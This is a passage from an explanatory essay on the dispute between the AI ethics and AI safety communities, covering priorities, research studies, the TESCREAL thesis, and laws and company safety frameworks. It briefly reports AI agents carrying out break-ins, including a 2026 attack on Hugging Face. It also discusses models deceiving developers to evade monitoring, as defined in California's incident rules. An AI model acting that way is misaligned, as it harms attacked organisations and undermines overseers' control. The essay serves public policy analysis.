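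In the *Wired* interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, Gebru asks, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge collapses, investigators look for the people who built it badly, and builders need permits. The comparison is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' break-ins, but a weaker reason to dismiss the people who study misalignment, because engineers also need to know why a bridge fell before they build a longer one. Many people who fear extinction also want AI developers to need permits.

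Exaggerated claims about AI's power can directly cause present harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that such claims have encouraged the use of AI in war and health care before it is ready, and have made people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. But a salesman's claim that software can diagnose cancer probably encourages this misplaced trust more than a researcher's warning that it may be impossible to control.

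The claim also doesn't easily explain Coxon's warning, which some critics called a publicity stunt. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) replies that none of them clearly explained how an employee could advertise a company by attacking it on his way out. This defends Coxon well but his former employers less well, because they can benefit from a sincere warning, and Lennard's argument doesn't require anyone to be lying.

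Swoboda and colleagues also question whether warnings of extinction are good advertising for AI companies. If they were, more companies should want to issue them. Industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and some AI companies do the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculation about the future could crowd out current problems, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called the debate about extinction a distraction.

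As the warnings spread, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, but the growth doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it impressed investors and frightened researchers at the same time.

The evidence on regulation is also mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it but signed several others on current problems such as deepfakes. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, notes that many on the left call alarm about AI "criti-hype", or criticism that spreads the industry's exaggerations. He disagrees, and describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence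 permanently. A company hoping for convenient rules would be unlikely to want such a ban. Gebru's accusation fits the White House standards much better, because companies that warn of extinction and then promise to supervise themselves get attention without taking on legal duties.

### Whose harm counts

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral objection that doesn't depend on whether talk of extinction diverts attention or money from present harm. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster. She argues that if society waits for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", it implies that the earlier threats did not matter.

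One reply is that extinction would kill marginalised people too, so wanting to prevent it can't show indifference to them. This is true but doesn't fully answer Whittaker, who objects to waiting. Suppose the residents of a poor district complain for years about a leaking chemical plant, and the city acts only when the wind blows the fumes to the mayor's house. Closing the plant protects everyone, but the residents can still reasonably say that the city ignored them.

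A better reply is that people may treat extinction as more urgent because it would be a larger harm, and permanent, whoever the victims were. Whether that is the real reason depends on the person. A researcher who works on loss of control and also supports compensation for wrongly rejected applicants is not implying anything insulting about anyone. An executive who calls for emergency action on superintelligence while fighting every discrimination claim against his company is much more open to Whittaker's charge.

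### Whether extinction should come first

In 2015 Gebru asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI rather than climate change. By her account to Duran, he answered that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. Simple arithmetic seems to support this way of setting priorities. There are about eight billion people alive. If a programme cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, the expected number of lives saved would be:

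0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so this would be like preventing thirteen years of malaria deaths. The figure is much larger if future people also count. At about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years, and the same 0.1 points would give 130 million of them, in expectation, the chance to live. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born is a loss to anyone, but the argument is strong enough to consider without counting future people.

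The weakest part of this calculation is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Estimates of the risk itself range from well under 1% to near certainty, and nobody could observe a fall from 5% to 4.9%. A programme might also increase the risk, as in Coxon's account of Anthropic, where a company that sets out to make AI safer may speed up the race. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.02 points, or 1.6 million lives. At even odds it is zero. This doesn't make the risk negligible, but the estimate of lives saved is no more reliable than the guess it is based on.

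*Tractability*, or how much difference extra effort makes, matters as much as the size of the problem. If $1 billion bought the full 0.1 points, each expected life saved would cost $125. If it bought only 0.001 points, it would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that some of the best can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the money would do more good there in the second case, but not in the first. Some present harms are also easy to reduce. The maker of the American health-care software removed most of its measured racial bias by changing what the software predicted.

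The calculation also treats every use of money as a choice about how to do the most good, which leaves out what people owe to those they have harmed. A hospital that injures a patient owes her compensation even if the money would save more lives abroad. Similarly, if a court finds that a company's hiring tool discriminated against applicants, the company can't meet its obligation to them by donating to alignment research. Expected lives are a better guide for a philanthropist deciding where to give than for an employer or a court dealing with a particular wrong.

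Most people who warn about extinction don't say that everything else should wait. The signatories of the one-sentence statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside other large risks, and Swoboda and colleagues note that many advocates consider both present and future dangers. The arithmetic gives governments a good reason to spend a substantial amount on preventing extinction, even if the true reduction in risk is much smaller than 0.1 points, but no reason to stop enforcing discrimination law.

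### The case for an alliance

Häggström thinks the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety rests mostly on misunderstandings, especially the idea that both draw on a fixed amount of attention and resources. If there has to be a conflict, he argues, the two communities should join forces against *AI accelerationists*, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible with few restrictions.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Their proposal threatened state laws against discrimination by hiring software as well as proposed laws on catastrophic risk. People concerned about present harm and people concerned about extinction both had reason to oppose it, and many did, without having to agree on how likely extinction is. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

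Some of the arguments after Coxon's resignation also combined the two framings. Futrelle wants strict regulation and points out that criminals could direct a swarm of agents at a water system even if no agent went rogue. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the danger as a reason to ask why private companies have so much power over the future, which is close to DAIR's 2023 complaint.

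An alliance between people worried about present harm and people worried about extinction is most promising where one rule addresses both concerns, such as independent testing before release or legal liability for damage. The alliance would be harder to maintain on open weights, because many researchers who study bias side with accelerationists on that issue, against people who fear misuse.

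## Why the two framings attract different researchers

An alliance would be easier if people who fear extinction and people who study discrimination already worked together. Three recent studies of published papers suggest that few of them do, though the number depends a lot on how they are counted. The reasons are harder to establish, because counts of papers don't show how researchers chose their field.

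### How far apart the communities are

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the vocabulary of their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The two communities are similar in size, so the figure would have been about 50% if authors had chosen co-authors regardless of community.

The clustering is therefore real, but 83.1% probably doesn't describe the whole network. About half of the authors had used both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to exactly 83.1% if every author is on one side or the other, so they seem to have left out the authors who used both or assigned them to a side.

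Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers have many co-authors, whatever they work on.

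Their figures on distance are also less dramatic than they first appear. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The boundary therefore makes some difference, but only 15.0% of pairs within AI ethics are connected that closely, so ethics researchers are, if anything, slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

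People can read each other's work without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what the papers discuss. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields. It gave 95.4% of papers low scores on both, which they call "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 covered both fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions in any depth, 59 engaged seriously with both, and 32 rejected the other field's framing.

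In most of these papers, "disengagement" probably means that the researchers had no reason to bring up the other field, not that they refused to discuss it. Someone who has found a faster way to train a fair lending model doesn't need to discuss loss of control.

Ethics papers rejected the other framing more often, with 26 papers (1.48%) against six (0.34%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears about loss of control assume AI works better than many systems in use do. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that their collection may miss what people write on social media and on the online forums where AI safety researchers do much of their arguing. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about which community is more hostile.

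The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The counts of 59 and 32 are therefore much less certain than the 95.4%, which is probably about right because 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

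### How a definition changes the count

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. In 2020 only 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted were about safety. By 2025 the share had reached 6.4%, slightly more than the 6.0% that were about ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Although the safety field warns the public about catastrophe, 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about catastrophic risk, a category that covers controlling misaligned models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities and biological weapons.

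These results depend partly on a narrow definition of safety. Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety only if it is mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They usually put social bias in language models under ethics, and much of the work on reliability and explanation in a separate category. They classify as safety only 27.3% of the papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Agreement between the two studies is much higher for ethics, at 81.1%.

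Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one in their own safety rules. But it lowers the share of safety papers that mention harm to people, since a study of racist chatbots will usually count as ethics. They also don't treat catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract about preventing an engineered plague might not count, even though a plague would kill people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call all of this research safety if it aims to reduce harm from AI. Combining Silva and Oduro's two groups on that basis would raise the share of safety papers that mention harm to people from 11% to about 55%.

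The 1.3% probably understates work on catastrophic risk too. The study counts each paper under one main topic, so a method for detecting deception inside a model could count as interpretability, which has 761 papers. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports. The growth in safety papers is less likely to result from how papers were counted, because the definition stayed the same throughout. But there were few highly capable systems to study in 2020, so some of the growth must reflect the spread of large language models.

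### Training and methods

The two communities use different kinds of evidence. Silva and Oduro recorded how often papers in each field used various methods and sources:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
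| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Researchers may choose problems they know how to study. A sociologist can interview rejected applicants but may not know how to trace a computation through a neural network, which a physicist may find much easier to study than the applicants. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) looks for a deeper cause in theories of knowledge. She contrasts *functionalist* evaluation, which treats a model as an isolated system to be scored, with *constructivist* approaches, which look at how people and institutions give the model's output meaning.

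However, the table doesn't show that researchers' training comes before their interest in a problem. Someone who already cares about discrimination might learn to interview people because the problem requires it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the effect of each field's mix of disciplines as an open question. Methods also vary a lot within AI ethics. At two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which is often studied mathematically. At the specialist ethics conferences, more of the work is on governance, accountability and public participation.

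### Funders and employers

AI safety recruits people in an unusually organised way. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe four parts of this system: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at an AI company because of discussions there about how to do the most good. By then, the same community has influenced what she reads, where she works and which risks she worries about.

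Money made this easier. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which paid for research, media and community projects and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views about AI. The fund collapsed with his company that November, but the community kept growing. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed says some computer science professors used the fund's money to take time off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Funders can evidently attract people who don't share their philosophy or haven't looked into it.

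Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in depth, so their paper cannot show that AI ethics recruits differently. AI ethics also has funders with a point of view, such as the Ford Foundation, which exists largely to fight inequality. AI ethics researchers more often work in universities, non-profits and companies' responsible-AI teams. Jobs on those company teams can be insecure. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in 2022, and Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams in 2023. University researchers can have trouble publishing. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited a journal issue on AI and power, told Hendrix that its authors had struggled to publish their papers elsewhere. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community.

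AI safety research depends less on companies than its reputation suggests. *What holds AI safety together?*, for which two social science students analysed 200 papers, found that universities were more central to the co-author network than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although each company published more papers than any single university. People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the best-connected quarter. The students picked the papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular in the field, and readers objected that 200 was too few. One reader also suggested that fellowship programmes, which take supervisors from universities, might make universities look more central than they are.

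Separate institutions may help keep the communities apart even after the original beliefs fade. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who worry about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety.

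A fellowship on extinction risk mostly attracts applicants who are already worried about it, so none of this shows that money creates beliefs. The organisers could learn more by comparing their fellows, a few years later, with applicants they narrowly rejected. If both groups had gone into AI safety at similar rates, the fellowship probably changed little.

### Beliefs about AI progress

People who expect AI to stay a limited tool have little reason to work on loss of control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

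Field had respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the statement that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists, while academics averaged 2.40. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people exaggerate catastrophic risks, and academics averaged 3.27. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

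The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting AI to seek power. Field suggests that communication about safety should start by explaining such concepts. But worry could instead lead to knowledge, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field tested knowledge of safety terms and general machine learning, but not of AI ethics terms such as disparate impact. A survey that included them might show that safety researchers know just as little about AI ethics.

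The sample is also weak. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. The survey had no category for AI ethics researchers, so it helps explain disagreement about extinction but doesn't allow a direct comparison of the two communities.

The same limit applies to a much larger study of arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimists with pessimists about existential risk and traced each conflict to the premises on which the two speakers disagreed. Of these root disagreements, 40.1% were about what causes what, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and only 11.1% about values.

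Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks some failures would leave no second chance. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. Evidence about how fast AI improves, and whether safeguards keep up, could in principle narrow disagreements like this one.

But a podcast's guests are not a sample of the two communities, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may have little in common with AI ethics researchers. LeCun, for example, clashed publicly with Gebru in 2020 over the causes of bias in AI. The guests were also mostly arguing about whether the danger is real. Values probably matter more when people decide which danger to work on first, because two researchers can agree that the risk of extinction is 2% and still choose different careers.

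### Moral outlook and personal experience

Some prominent people rank the harms explicitly. In interviews that Silva and Oduro quote, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that "once we're all extinct", the other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton said that being replaced by a more intelligent species was a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, have an extra reason to agree.

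AI ethics researchers are more likely to start from harm that they or people like them have experienced. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software didn't detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. This led to her work on *Gender Shades*. Personal feelings can also lead people to AI safety. Yoshua Bengio has said that after ChatGPT appeared, he turned to the subject partly because he was thinking about the future of his children and grandson.

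These stories explain individual choices well, but none of the three studies of papers recorded the authors' race, sex or background. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, describes effective altruism as "overwhelmingly white male". The movement's own surveys from around that time partly support her: roughly 70% of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. People who rarely suffer discrimination plausibly find it easier to concentrate on other dangers. But in a well-known American survey from the 1990s, white men rated most hazards less risky than women and non-white men did, so privilege doesn't simply make people more afraid of technology.

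### "Stochastic Parrots" and its aftermath

Many people in AI ethics also came to distrust AI companies because of one dispute. In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from more text than anyone can check, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

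Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She said she would do so if Google met certain conditions, and that otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

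"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021, and the organisers suspended Google's sponsorship. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, founded the research institute DAIR that December with money from foundations to keep it independent of technology companies. She and her supporters understandably came to doubt that executives who warned about extinction wanted anyone to hold them to account.

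The dispute can't have created the two communities, because FAccT began in 2018 and Bostrom's book came out in 2014. A bad experience with an employer doesn't always have the same effect, either. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and complained that the company put new products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, another AI company. People who think somebody will build superintelligence anyway have a reason to stay close to the developers, but Gebru rejects that assumption.

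The name "stochastic parrot" has also encouraged the belief that a model only imitates text, so it seems absurd to worry that it might seize power. That inference is much weaker after the break-ins of 2026. The paper's warnings about energy, prejudice and misplaced trust don't depend on it, and they may matter more when models are useful enough for millions of people to rely on.

### The TESCREAL thesis

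Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres give the most ambitious explanation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven sets of ideas:

- transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome human biological limits
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligence will suddenly transform the world
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through space
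- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres argue that these groups share members, funders and a vision of a technological utopia. They trace the vision to eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children, partly because both treat intelligence as a way to rank people. In their view, the founders of the leading AI companies took the goal of building superintelligence from these groups. The groups' members believe superintelligence will bring either paradise or extinction, so the people building it and the people warning about it belong to one tradition. Torres, who spent ten years in that tradition and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the reason these companies exist.

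The claim about the companies has the best support. Shane Legg was writing about superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Anthropic's early investors included Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded research on existential risk. There is also a historical link to eugenics, because Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

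Critics object to treating the seven groups as one. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores left-wing transhumanists. Ozy Brennan wrote in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that the acronym hides deep disagreements between the groups. Torres told Hendrix there was "maybe something to" a separate complaint that the left has no equally compelling vision of the future. Burrell answered that AI doesn't need a grand vision and that engineers should build tools for specific problems, such as diagnosing a disease.

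Where an idea came from is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", helped invent the statistics of correlation, and researchers now use those methods to show that software discriminates. The thesis doesn't explain everyone who fears extinction either. Turing and Wiener were worried long before most of these groups existed, and Hinton and Bengio reached similar conclusions after decades in mainstream AI research.

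Silva and Oduro rely on the thesis to explain why none of the 2,182 safety papers they examined named Black communities in its abstract. They measured that absence, but their explanation for it is still a conjecture. Researchers may send work on race to conferences whose reviewers know the subject, and much of that work counts as ethics under the narrow definition of safety. A better test would compare safety researchers who entered the field through effective altruism with those who came from ordinary computer science. If both groups write about race equally rarely, the ideology is probably not the main reason.

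## Which harms laws and company safety rules cover

A narrow definition of safety matters more in a law than in a count of research papers, because the legal definition determines when a company has to act. In the United States, Colorado's legislators started with unfair decisions about individuals, while California's started with disasters.

### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined *algorithmic discrimination* as any unlawful difference in treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a trait such as age, race or disability. The definition covered discrimination against a single person, such as one rejected applicant. Companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Companies using these systems would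 also have had to assess each one every year, and a developer that learned its system had probably discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

These Colorado rules never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement without the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)).

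The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is triggered when software materially influences an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection, whether or not the decision was discriminatory. From January 2027, the company must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with the power to change the decision, though the company has to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

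These rights will help people whose records contain mistakes. They are less likely to expose discrimination, because the law no longer makes companies look for it. A woman over 50 could learn that software had ranked her low, but not that it had ranked most people over 50 low. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide the fault between the software's maker and the company that used it, so a maker that blames its customers, as Workday does, could still owe a share of the damages.

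California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

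| | Colorado's 2024 act (never in effect) | Colorado from January 2027 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Known or foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination | A decision against someone that software materially influenced | Risk of a disaster involving one of three kinds of conduct |
| Smallest harm that counts | One person treated unlawfully | One person refused something important | 51 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
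| Systems covered | Any AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Similar | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations |
| Main duties | Reasonable care and yearly assessments | Notice, correction and human review | Publishing and following a safety framework, and reporting incidents |

California's threshold is far below extinction, since a bus crash can injure 51 people. But the three kinds of conduct are ones AI safety researchers worry about, and the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up one person at a time. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, or a hiring tool wrongly rejected a million people, neither case would meet the threshold.

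### An attack that may not have been reportable

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arguably wasn't one. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and that harm must be at least as serious as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get round monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

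OpenAI's agents may have met the first two conditions. The third is the hardest to establish, because the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage. In August a state emergency-services official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way.

Arnold and Llerena object that developers must report an incident only once they know how dangerous it was, even though reporting is meant to help establish this. They would require short reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, including in unreleased models. Their criticism is convincing even for someone who cares only about catastrophes, since a law that requires reports only after mass injury will leave out most of the warnings. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after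 the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm, with different duties for each. Some uses are illegal whatever the size of the model. These include using manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Police may not use live face recognition in public except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

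The Act treats other uses, such as hiring and lending, as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

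The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. These developers must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice, under which they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

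The Act's rules therefore cover manipulation twice. The ban could apply to a chatbot that tricks one vulnerable person into seriously harming himself, and a model that could mislead millions poses a systemic risk. Discrimination is not among the four named risks, although companies that follow the code must also look for other threats to fundamental rights.

The Act's duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025. Its main protection against bias, which covers European applicants whom software rejects unfairly, will apply more than two years later. The Commission proposed this delay largely because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so the delay doesn't show that European lawmakers care more about loss of control.

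### Changes at the government institutes

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit but did not limit it to catastrophes. For example, its researchers continued to study political persuasion, including in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

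In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to outside partners of the American institute, part of NIST, left out "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign AI systems. The new administration disliked much of the work on fairness and was also suspicious of regulation in the name of safety, which explains the change better than a fear of extinction does.

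By September 2026 that administration was asking companies for safety commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are set. An auditor who specialises in computer security may be a poor judge of whether a model discriminates.

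### Company safety frameworks

Most leading AI companies have also written their own rules, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*. A company chooses a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company might have to filter users' questions and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

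These rules are no longer purely voluntary, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the loss-of-control assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company's own promise can therefore become a legal duty, but the law may not cover risks that the company left out of its framework.

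Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. A model could work much worse for Black users, or disadvantage them in housing or employment, without triggering any safeguard. Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

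In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and said it would address the risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework.

Companies defend narrow triggers by arguing that a rule that can stop a release should be clear and reserved for the worst outcomes. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than California's. Discrimination usually does not meet these criteria because it is an old problem, it accumulates over many decisions, and courts can sometimes compensate the victims. Companies also test for bias separately, and they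 could argue that anti-discrimination law already deals with it.

A capability threshold is also a poor safeguard against discrimination, because a model doesn't need to be powerful to treat people unfairly. In the mortgage study described earlier, the widest gap came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that would not come close to any company's threshold for weapons.

Silva and Oduro answer that whoever writes the framework decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. The companies wrote theirs internally, without public deliberation or consulting the affected communities. Frameworks also determine which tests get built, and those tests affect which work researchers can fund and publish. A family that loses a house to a biased lending model may never recover the years of lost wealth, even if a court awards compensation.

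The critics are right that companies could write a trigger for discrimination. American regulators have long treated it as a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. A vendor could promise to suspend a hiring tool that fell below that level until someone had investigated. This would work less well for the general-purpose model behind the tool, because the model's treatment of applicants can change with the wording of a request. NVIDIA's approach is a reasonable compromise for such a model, because a committee can consider the circumstances before deciding what to do.

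### Suits under consumer-protection law

State attorneys general can sue AI companies over misleading safety claims without choosing between the two framings. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

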